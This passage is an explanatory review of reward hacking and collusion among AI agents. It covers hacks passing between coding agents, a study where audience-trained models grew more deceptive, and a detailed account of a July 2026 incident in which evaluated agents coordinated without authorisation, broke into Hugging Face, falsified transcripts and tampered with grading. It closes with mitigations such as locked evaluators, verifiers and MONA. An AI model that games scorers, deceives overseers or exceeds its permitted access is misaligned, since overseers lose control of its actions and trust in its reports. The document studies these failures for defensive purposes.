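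Even the worst aggregators did better than a rule that always takes a passing submission, which would deliver the source agent's submission whenever it was the only one to pass. Reading the code clearly helped, and it may help more here than in routing because the aggregator sees the answer before it decides. A model's willingness to copy a hack was also a poor predictor of whether it would deliver one as an aggregator. Qwen3-235B often copied the configuration-file hack from a colleague's solutions to other problems, but it never delivered a hack as an aggregator.

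The near-zero rates may understate how much of the hack remains when an honest submission also passes. An aggregator could combine a working program from one coder with the source agent's configuration file from another. The result wouldn't count as a confirmed hack, but the file would still be in the team's code.

### Why hard tasks are more exposed

In the aggregation experiment, an honest submission that passed protected the team against hacks, but on hard problems there may not be one. If three honest coders each pass 80% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail on fewer than 1% of problems. If each passes 30% of the time, all three fail on 34% of problems, and at 10% each, they all fail on 73%. A hack that skips the problem passes about as often whether the problem is easy or hard, so it is most likely to be the only passing submission on the hardest problems.

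More attempts don't solve this. Suppose each attempt solves a problem with probability p and passes the check without solving it with probability f. A team that keeps trying until something passes ends up with a real solution with probability

p / (p + f)

however many attempts it can afford. With f at 1%, the result is real 97% of the time if p is 30%, but only half the time if p is 1%. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), the researchers make the general argument that false passes limit accuracy regardless of the computing budget. On two sets of programming problems with incomplete tests, they found that weaker models produced more false passes. The best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the cost of accepting wrong programs. Nobody has to be cheating for this to happen, since a program with an ordinary bug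 can also get past an incomplete test.

### Competing for an audience of models

Selection has a more lasting effect on behaviour when developers train a model on the winning answers. El and Zou (2025) studied this in *Moloch's Bargain* with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. They had instructions to stay faithful to the source.

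For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers, voters or readers, who each chose one message and explained why. The simpler training method taught the model to produce the message the majority preferred. The other method also taught it to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then compared the trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT-4o to flag problems in their messages.

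The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against the untrained one, in points above 50%.

| Task and problem | Qwen, gain | Qwen, messages flagged | Llama, gain | Llama, messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populism | 3.0 | 26.7% → 29.9% | 4.9 | 23.0% → 25.0% |
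| Social media: disinformation | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | 7.5 | 1.6% → 1.9% | 2.4 | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Approval rose in every task, and most of the problems became more common. For example, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. El and Zou call this pattern "Moloch's Bargain", meaning that models become less aligned as they compete more successfully.

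The 188.6% increase in disinformation that the paper reports is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, so more than 95% of the posts were still not flagged. The disinformation check looked only for numbers and quantitative claims missing from the source, so it would flag an accurate figure that the model had added and miss a false claim without a number.

It is less clear that the audience rewarded the false claims. Qwen's sales pitches hardly won more often after training, but misrepresentation rose. Llama's posts won more often while disinformation fell. El and Zou compare whole models and don't report whether flagged messages beat unflagged ones. They also don't report results for a model trained on randomly chosen messages, which would show how much of the change came from the extra training itself.

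Agents can also win contracts through effective deception. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Ying et al., 2026), agents bid for work and rewrote their own instructions between rounds. They came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. But lying more is not enough by itself. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents were deceptive by default, before any adaptation. Explicit permission to deceive made them fabricate more in single-round bidding but did not improve their win rates.

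### What a simulated audience can show

A simulated audience shows which messages a particular model prefers when it plays a set of characters, and what another model learns from those preferences. El and Zou's example characters include Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. All twenty of their audience members ran on the same model, so a majority vote can't remove the biases they share. El and Zou also suggest that some gains may come from matching the audience model's style.

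They repeated the experiments with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. Approval rose again, on average by at least as much as before. Misrepresentation and populism also increased, by averages of 18% and 19% relative to the untrained models, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The gains in approval were more consistent across audiences than the losses in truthfulness.

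A test with people supports the gains but not the explanation for them. In 925 comparisons, 38 participants preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated result. The reported significance test treats all 925 choices as independent, but each person judged about 25 pairs, so the test overstates the certainty of the result. Participants said which description would make them more likely to buy, but they never received a product, so they could not discover a false claim. Real customers can return goods and leave bad reviews, and El and Zou acknowledge that outside knowledge might lead real users to penalise fabrication.

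El and Zou argue that a simulated audience is close to the real one in markets where AI assistants do the buying. This is plausible if the assistant sees only the two pitches, as the simulated audience did in their experiments. An assistant that checks the seller's claims against the manufacturer's specifications would reward different messages, and the experiments don't show what a seller would learn from it.

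## The July 2026 case of OpenAI agents working against an evaluation's scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents did this without researchers planting a hack, but there was no control group because nobody had set this up as a study of reward hacking.

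OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. The main outside source is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

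### The real scorer and the one the agents imagined

The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to obtain a hidden piece of data called a *flag*. OpenAI wanted to know whether its models could exploit such weaknesses and used a correct flag as the proxy for that ability. The instructions told the agents to use only the specified weakness and claimed that any other approach would fail.

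The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness. OpenAI found that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. If that figure counts each task once, the agents discussed at most 15 of the other 700. This suggests that agents sought each other out mainly when they were stuck, although an unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible.

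The agents also rarely gave up. When a task is impossible, as with Vaid's problems that had a faulty test, an agent can pass only by cheating. Even a cheat that is unlikely to work is then worth trying, unless the agent gets credit for reporting the fault.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right one for any task. But some had read the benchmark's paper and code, which describe a scorer that also checks whether the agent used the intended weakness, and concluded that it would reject a flag obtained any other way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so it would have accepted the flags. The agents spent days trying to get around a requirement that OpenAI had not imposed, and their attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

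The attack was therefore an attempted reward hack aimed at an imagined proxy. It also suggests a limit to stricter checking. The strict evaluator worked in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles, where an honest answer could still earn the reward. When honest work can't pass, an agent that expects a stricter check may attack the check.

### From a request for help to an attack

OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July and launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

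Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on a message board where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there, creating a shared record that OpenAI had never intended to provide.

Agents that had seen a flag illegitimately called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to search their transcripts for the flag's first appearance. They sometimes warned newcomers not to look. To make their cheating pass as legitimate work, agents tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, falsify their transcripts, and tamper with the grading. One agent acted as orchestrator and sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to it.

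The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. Agents hoped that material stored there, such as records of other evaluation runs, would reveal how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one agent posted working login details. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others switched to the attack. METR counts 533 agents as active on the board in this period, and more than 90% of them joined the attack, though some may have joined only briefly. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files concerned the attack.

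Many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July. METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. In its technical report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the Hugging Face break-in the next day.

### What the logs show about motive

The messages and commands are good evidence of what the agents did and when, but the agents' motives have to be inferred, mostly from their written reasoning. METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label the reason or reasons each one gave.

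| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A task solution or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program to be attacked | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

When the analysis assigned each agent one main motive, about 60% wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' records. METR concludes that the attack was mainly about the scorer rather than stealing answers. OpenAI puts more weight on answers, calling attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Both motives are consistent with reward hacking, and METR acknowledges that they were often hard to separate. Records of earlier runs, for example, could contain both answers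 and information about the scorer.

METR's percentages are rough. The analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the researchers had no time to check its labels in detail. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The agents' written reasons may also differ from what actually caused their behaviour.

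The agents' situation gives some independent support to METR's reading. They could already produce the flags, so a list of correct flags would not have helped them. A worked solution might have, but many agents were confident that their task had none.

There is clearer evidence that agents knew the attack was outside their task, because they often wrote this down. One acknowledged this but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none tried. A few agents refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering.

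Agents deliberately falsified command results in at least 96 transcripts. All the cases METR found were small tests, and the agents said they were trying to fool the scorer. METR found little reasoning about deceiving people, but it can't rule out more elaborate falsification, which would have been harder to detect.

### The causes OpenAI lists

OpenAI names four patterns that contributed: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

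The first and third have some support from the model's training. During a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and OpenAI says training reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised communication also increased during such a run. According to the technical report, an agent first wrote a note to others on 12 May, when it needed a file it couldn't reach. Agents built an earlier message board from such notes, and the main model trained while that board existed. The model may therefore have started the July evaluation inclined to look for other agents. OpenAI believes this inclination began with legitimate training in which agents delegate work to each other.

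For the fourth pattern, OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead. A manager's approval had a similar effect in Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing experiment, but the agent that posted "GO" had no authority to give approval.

Nobody has tested these explanations by removing one cause and running the evaluation again. That would be difficult now, because OpenAI (2026) deactivated the main model after the incident and restricted its own researchers' access to it. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. This shows that circumstances matter, but the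 comparison changed several of them at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of contact between agents.

The outside investigation could not settle the question either. Its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern, and METR could not query the main model. OpenAI could redact non-public information. In an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, critics argued that this power, together with METR's dependence on OpenAI for future access, meant the report was not truly independent. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access. It says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

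### What the group added

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson (2026) writes that the agents influenced one another, using methods that others had found and citing their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. He argues that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to groups, because a group can have dangerous abilities that none of its members has.

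An agent working alone can't observe how the scorer handles its answer, because its run ends when it submits. METR found that on the message board, agents about to finish left behind programs that reported on the scorer after the agents had stopped. One report included the beginning of the command that started the scorer. Agents could also pass on unfinished work. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the orchestrator.

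These experiments could ruin an agent's own run. Each agent had its own task and score, with no shared reward to make up for the loss, yet METR saw no sign of free riding. Part of the explanation is that poisoned agents thought they had little to lose. One with a large remaining budget agreed to sacrifice its run after others urged it to, reasoning that its own prospects were already close to zero. That doesn't explain why an agent would help at all, which may be a result of training in teamwork.

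The agents that joined the group were not typical, so its influence is easy to overestimate. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6% of them. The participation rate of over 90% applies to this self-selected group and is weak evidence of how an average agent would respond to the same messages.

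Agents built on the same model may also do the same thing without influencing each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a harmless case in which 18 of 30 agents starting a software project independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. In July, the OpenAI agent that started the main message board didn't know that others had set up a different one about five hours earlier. Some agents might therefore have attacked Hugging Face independently, for similar reasons, once they had a method. Vaid's controlled experiments make it plausible that seeing other agents attack also influenced them. The July logs aren't enough to separate the two causes, because participation rose from about 20% to over 90% after an agent showed that the attack worked, which gave the others both a method and an example.

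Anthropic directly compared a group of collaborating agents with separate agents on the authorised task of finding security flaws in 15 open-source projects. In the group, 45 agents running Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. The separate agents each searched an assigned part of the code.

| | Group | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Text generated, in millions of tokens | 27 | 6.5 |
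| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |

About half of the flaws the group found were in code that the separate agents had not been told to search. Without those, the group's rate is about 5 flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. Much of the group's advantage came from its freedom to choose where to look. The methods also complemented each other, since both found only 12 of the same flaws. Anderson expects coordination to help more in a real attack, because attackers can combine discoveries and act before defenders respond. Anthropic's experiment measured skill, so it doesn't show whether a group is more willing than separate agents to break rules.

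Cooperation also depends on the agents' goals. Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies sabotaged each other, and some locked the others out, although 98% of the runs with its Mythos 5 model ended in a truce. When agents had compatible goals in a pricing game, they colluded even without a private channel, by matching each other's publicly listed prices. OpenAI's agents had different tasks, but a general way past the scorer would have helped every agent that was stuck.

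Agents built on another developer's model have coordinated in a similar way. Anderson cites a UK AI Security Institute report that Mythos 5 agents used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. The July case is therefore less likely to have depended on a peculiarity of one OpenAI model. However, both cases come from cybersecurity tests, which ask agents to look for ways around technical barriers.

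## Design choices that make exploitation more or less likely

Many agents can reach the program that scores them without leaving their workspace. A coding agent often works in a folder that also holds the tests, and an agent that trains machine-learning models may find the scoring program next to the training program. Such an agent can raise its score by doing better work or by editing the tests or scoring program. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, spent days in July trying to reach a scorer that ran outside their workspace.

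### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured how often agents edit the program that scores them. The agents' three tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. Their instructions asked for a better score and did not mention tampering. When the agents could edit every file, they changed the evaluation in about half of the runs, and the altered score counted. When the system instead ran an untouched copy of the scoring program stored elsewhere, the agents' edits had no effect.

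Locking the evaluator this way raised the median running time by 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent edited nothing, the strictest lock added only about 2%.

The lock works by design, because the system never runs the agent's copy of the evaluation program, so edits to that copy can't affect the scores. The rate of attempts is less certain. Atinafu and Cohen counted any edit to the program, whatever its purpose, but reported scores often rose well above the true ones, so at least some edits were harmful. Half of the runs came from each of two agent designs, so a rate of one half could mean that one design always edited the program and the other never did. The models were small and old, with about 1 and 7 billion parameters.

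Locking only the scorer leaves the test data exposed. With that protection alone, a scripted attack that read the held-out answers during training succeeded in every run. Blocking access to the answers stopped that attack but left the scorer open to editing, so preventing both exploits required both measures. Even then, the scorer can still be flawed, like the one that accepted bare lists in the train puzzles of Helff and colleagues.

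### Hidden tests and a way to stop

If an agent can't see the tests, it can't write code for particular test inputs. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests for their impossible software tasks, successful cheating fell to nearly zero. Hiding the tests also made agents solve fewer of the ordinary versions of the tasks, probably because tests often contain details that the written description leaves out.

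Letting agents read the tests but not change them restored the lost performance. How well this protects against cheating depends on the methods a model uses. On one set of tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats, which read-only access prevents. GPT-5 and o3 also cheated in ways that read-only access does not stop. They wrote special cases for the test inputs, returned objects that compare as equal to anything, or counted how often the tests called a function and changed the answer accordingly.

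Hiding the tests from a coding agent isn't enough if it can read a tester's notes that quote them, or old result files in a shared folder. Feedback on each submission also gradually reveals the tests. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on ordinary software tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on impossible ones from 33% to 38%. If one task in ten had faulty tests, feedback would add 2.7 passes and 0.5 cases of cheating per 100 tasks. This estimate leaves out any cheating on the ordinary tasks, so it makes feedback look better than it is.

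An agent facing an impossible task also needs a way to finish without passing. The option to ask for human help reduced GPT-5's cheating far more than Claude Opus 4.1's, and it lowered o3's rate from 49% to 12%, with slightly worse results on ordinary tasks. Strict instructions also help, but less on large tasks. They nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems but lowered its rate only from 66% to 54% on larger software tasks.

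Rewarding agents during training for reporting that a task is impossible can lead them to give up on tasks they could have solved. Suppose a passing solution earns 1, a failed one earns 0, and a report that the task is impossible earns 0.4. An agent then does best to report every task that it has less than a 40% chance of passing, including many that it could have solved with more effort. Rewarding only correct reports avoids this, but someone then has to establish which tasks are impossible.

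### Reviewing work before anyone uses it

A reviewer that reads the code can catch hacks that an automatic check misses. Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review in teams where the planner was their hacking Qwen model. In *self-review*, the coder is prompted before each submission to reread its program and judge whether it solves the problem for any valid input or merely gets past the grader. The coder then rewrites or resubmits the program. In the other, a separate *verifier* model accepts or rejects the coder's submission.

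Self-review reduced hacking for every coder, but most still produced some confirmed hacks. The coder reviews its work in the same conversation where it read and followed the hacking plan, so it may repeat its earlier justification. Separate verifiers blocked most hacks. When Hu and colleagues also sent each rejection back to the planner and coder as feedback, all thirteen verifiers reduced the number of hacks delivered, several to zero or nearly zero.

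These results don't show which method is better, because the two experiments counted hacks differently and allowed different numbers of attempts. For self-review, the researchers counted every problem on which the coder submitted a hack at any point. For verifiers in the feedback loop, they counted only hacks that reached the final delivery.

Most verifiers accepted more hacks when they saw a message saying that the submission had passed all its tests. A confirmed hack has passed the leaky evaluator by definition, and so has nearly every real solution that reaches the verifier. The message therefore does almost nothing to help the verifier tell them apart, and mainly gives it a reason to trust both. Verifiers that saw the message also tended to accept hacks from commercial coders more often than hacks from open models, perhaps because the stronger coders wrote more convincing ones.

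Even the verifiers that accepted almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. Hu and colleagues confirmed this by reading the programs. A *false accept* is a hack that the verifier accepts, and a *false reject* is a genuine solution that it rejects. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of hacks and 90% of genuine solutions. The table applies this verifier to the hacking coder from the example with 100 programming jobs and to a mostly honest coder.

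| | Hacking coder | Mostly honest coder |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine solutions that pass the automatic check | 40 | 50 |
| Hacks that pass the automatic check | 50 | 2 |
| Genuine solutions rejected (false rejects) | 4 | 5 |
| Hacks accepted (false accepts) | 5 | 0.2 |
| Hacks among delivered work, without the verifier | 56% | 3.8% |
| Hacks among delivered work, with the verifier | 12% | 0.4% |

With the hacking coder, the verifier stops 45 hacks and loses 4 solutions. With the mostly honest coder, it stops 1.8 hacks on average and loses 5 solutions, so the verifier is worthwhile there only if the harm from one delivered hack exceeds the benefit of about 2.8 solutions.

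Letting the coder resubmit makes a false reject less harmful, but it also gives a hack more chances to pass. If a verifier accepts each hack with a probability of 5% and its verdicts are independent, a coder that submits four hacks in a row will get at least one accepted 18.5% of the time.

Review also affects whether hacks spread. Let a_H be the probability that the verifier accepts a hack, and a_N the probability that it accepts other passing work. If only accepted submissions reach the next agent, Hu and colleagues show that the propagation factor becomes

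R_gate = R × a_H / a_N

The verifier in the table lowers R in the earlier hard-task example from 1.5 to 1.5 × 0.1/0.9, or about 0.17, so a rare hack dies out. The justified hacks that Gemini 3.1 Pro copied had an estimated R of 3.40. To bring that below 1, a verifier that accepts 90% of genuine work must accept fewer than 26% of hacks, or fewer than 14% if the true R is at the top of the 95% interval. A verifier that rejects 80% of both hacks and genuine work does not change R, because its effect depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates.

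The formula assumes that a_H stays constant, but it may not, because the justifications that made hacks easier to copy could also make them easier to approve. Rejected work also has to be removed from the shared record, or agents may still copy it, as some did in Vaid's experiment with an AI reviewer.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Adding more judges is an effective way to reduce false accepts only if the judges make different mistakes. If three independent judges each accept 10% of faulty submissions, a majority will accept 2.8% of them (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³).

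Now suppose the judges have a common blind spot. In 56% of cases all three share a single verdict, and in the other 44% they decide independently. Each judge is still wrong 10% of the time in both kinds of case, but the correlation between any two judges' errors is 0.56.

| | One judge | Three independent judges | Three correlated judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accepts faulty work | 10% | 2.8% | 6.8% |
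| All judges accept faulty work | 10% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

With correlated judges, a unanimous verdict is hardly more reassuring than a majority.

The figure of 0.56 comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two answers was better in 400 cases where the right choice was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right in about 98% of cases, but it was right in 93.3%.

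A common summary of this loss is the effective number of judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For these three judges it is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. It measures how much independent information their average vote contains, and it doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be.

Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different developers were about as correlated as judges from the same developer. The average correlation was 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. It was only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open model, so adding five open models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8.

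The open models made independent mistakes, but they were right only 66% of the time, and the mixed panel's majority was right less often (91.5% of cases) than the panel of three. On a set of safety questions, where the frontier models had less of an advantage, the mixed panel did better (71.3% against 68.0%).

Adding similar judges helps little, because the effective number of independent judges, n_eff, can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The best single judge was more accurate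 than the panel on two of three datasets and about equally accurate on the third. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

Kohli measured errors against the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of judge, and found correlated errors there too.

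The relation between judge and worker also matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used a strong model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same developer or family, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have made the same mistake. A verifier built on the same model as the coder it checks is likely to have this problem.

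Judges can also make the same error because they rely on the same information. If three unrelated models all read the same message saying that the tests passed, they may all accept the same hack.

Correlated errors among judges do more damage when a worker trains against the panel. A trick that fools one judge will often fool the majority, so the worker needs to find only one such trick. This may be why the judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training also lost accuracy.

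### Paying an agent to find faults

Two agents that share a reward can both gain when one approves the other's work too easily. Rewarding them so that one agent's gain is the other's loss removes this joint benefit. In *debate*, two agents defend opposing answers before a judge, and the one that convinces the judge wins the reward. In a *prover–verifier game*, a prover learns to write solutions that convince a verifier, while the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Some provers argue for wrong answers on purpose, which gives the verifier practice. Both designs assume that a judge can often follow an explanation of a fault it would not have found by itself.

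An agent rewarded for finding faults may invent them. Suppose a critic receives a reward of 1 when the judge upholds its objection and a penalty of c when the judge dismisses it. If the judge upholds a share v of valid objections and a share f of invented ones, inventing an objection reduces the critic's reward on average when c is greater than f/(1 − f), and raising a valid one increases it on average when c is less than v/(1 − v).

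| Judge | Valid objections upheld | Invented objections upheld | Penalties c that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 80% | 20% | 0.25 to 4 |
| Easily persuaded | 80% | 60% | 1.5 to 4 |
| Unable to tell the difference | 80% | 80% | none |

The penalty doesn't need precise tuning if the judge is discerning, but no penalty works if the judge can't tell good objections from bad. Winning the argument is now the proxy objective, and an agent can game that too. A judge that accepts the word "Solution" as an answer could be just as easy to fool in a debate.

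Opposed rewards also don't help when both agents have the same blind spot, since neither will mention a fault it can't see. A critic rewarded only for finding faults also faces the verifier's dilemma.

In a prover–verifier game, the verifier keeps learning as the prover finds new tricks, unlike a fixed judge. But the verifier needs training examples with known correct answers. These are easiest to get in mathematics and programming, where a strict automatic check may already be available. The verifier also trains only against the tricks its provers discover.

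### Approving a step before its outcome is known

Some hacks need preparation. An agent that writes easy tests gains nothing at that moment, but its later program passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this, because it credits each action with the rewards that follow from it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this link. In their method, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", training rewards each step only with

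r_MONA = r_I + r_A

where r_I is the immediate reward for the step and r_A is an overseer's approval, based on how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer must not base the approval on what actually happened afterwards. An agent can therefore still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways whose value the overseer can see in advance.

The clearest experiment used one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in both roles of a tester-and-coder system. It first wrote tests for a programming problem, and a judge scored whether each test was correct but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. It then wrote a program and earned reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed only those tests. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

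In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to describe applicants of some nationalities in a more negative tone and later used that tone to make its decision, which the monitor did not detect. The model trained with MONA did not do this. The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment, because the ordinarily trained model still hid the nationality when the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of it.

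MONA stops working when the approval depends on results. Farquhar and colleagues let an unchanging copy of the model make the loan decision and used the outcome as approval for the rewritten text. The writer learned to signal nationality through its tone, and the copy responded. Similarly, if designers of a team of agents approve a planner's work by having a coder carry it out and scoring the result, the planner has a reason to write plans that game the score.

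MONA also has no effect on hacks that take a single step. A model can still write the expected test answers straight into its program, or persuade the overseer that a bad step is good. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent trained with MONA will miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and they don't recommend the method for current systems. They also cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a model trained one step at a time may still learn to pursue longer-term goals. MONA removes the reward for planning a multi-step hack, but the model may have other reasons to plan one.

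It is unsettled whether an AI overseer can give good enough approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied this in a small grid world from the original experiments. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and then score by pushing in two. In the published results, an ordinarily trained agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of cases. An agent trained with MONA and perfect approval never blocked it and completed the intended task 99.9% of the time.

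Heath replaced the perfect approval with a trained classifier. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the low success rate may come from too little training. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence, because an agent that usually fails at the task may not have learned enough to exploit it.

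### The choices compared

The table also includes the design choices from earlier sections. The ratings in the last column depend on how directly an experiment tested the choice and on how many models and settings it covered.

| Choice | What it does | Cost or weakness | Evidence that it reduces hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the evaluator | Prevents edits from changing the score | Adds 25–31% to running time; leaves test data and weak tests exposed | Strong for edits to the scorer, by design |
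| Hide the tests | Prevents agents from aiming at particular tests | Agents solve fewer ordinary tasks; tests can leak through shared files | Moderate; one study |
| Let agents report an impossible task | Gives them an honest way to finish | Some models hardly use it; a flat reward encourages giving up | Moderate; large effect in some models |
| Self-review | Makes the coder question its own program | Most coders still hack | Moderate; many models, one kind of task |
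| Separate verifier | Blocks hacks before others use them | Rejects some genuine work; a pass message makes most verifiers more lenient | Moderate; many models, one kind of task |
| Judges with different errors | Makes it harder to fool a majority | Weaker judges add their own mistakes | Strong that judges share errors, weak that mixing them prevents hacking |
| Debate and prover–verifier games | Remove the joint gain from lax approval | Agents may learn to win the argument | An argument from incentives |
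| Approval before the outcome (MONA) | Removes the reward for preparing a later hack | Misses good strategies; no help against single-step hacks | Moderate; three artificial settings |
| Reward verdicts for their evidence | Makes approval without evidence unprofitable | Needs a definite rule; reviewers may not read the evidence | Moderate; large effect, but one game and one model |
| Penalise what a monitor flags | Makes detected hacks costly | Workers may learn to evade the monitor | Mixed; works in some tasks with a strong monitor |
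| Counterfactual credit | Rewards each agent for its own effect | Also rewards an agent's own effect on the judge's errors | Weak; one student project, and theory suggests otherwise |
| Limit agents' memory | Removes the record that sustains collusion | Agents lose information they need | Moderate; two studies of one game |
| Delay acceptance labels until after an audit | Withholds apparent permission to copy | The method is still visible | Weak; experiments varied the labels, not their timing |
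| Warnings from honest agents | Explain the fault and repeat the rule | Much less effective once a cheat counts as accepted | Moderate; controlled, but mostly one model |
| Add correct work to the shared record | Dilutes hacks | May need about half of all candidates | Weak; one model, three chains per condition |
| Publish private deals and reliable records | Lets honest agents check claims | Agents lose privacy | Weak; two small tests |
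| Rely less on the top score | Gives inflated scores less influence | Also gives accurate scores less influence | Weak; modest gains in robot control |
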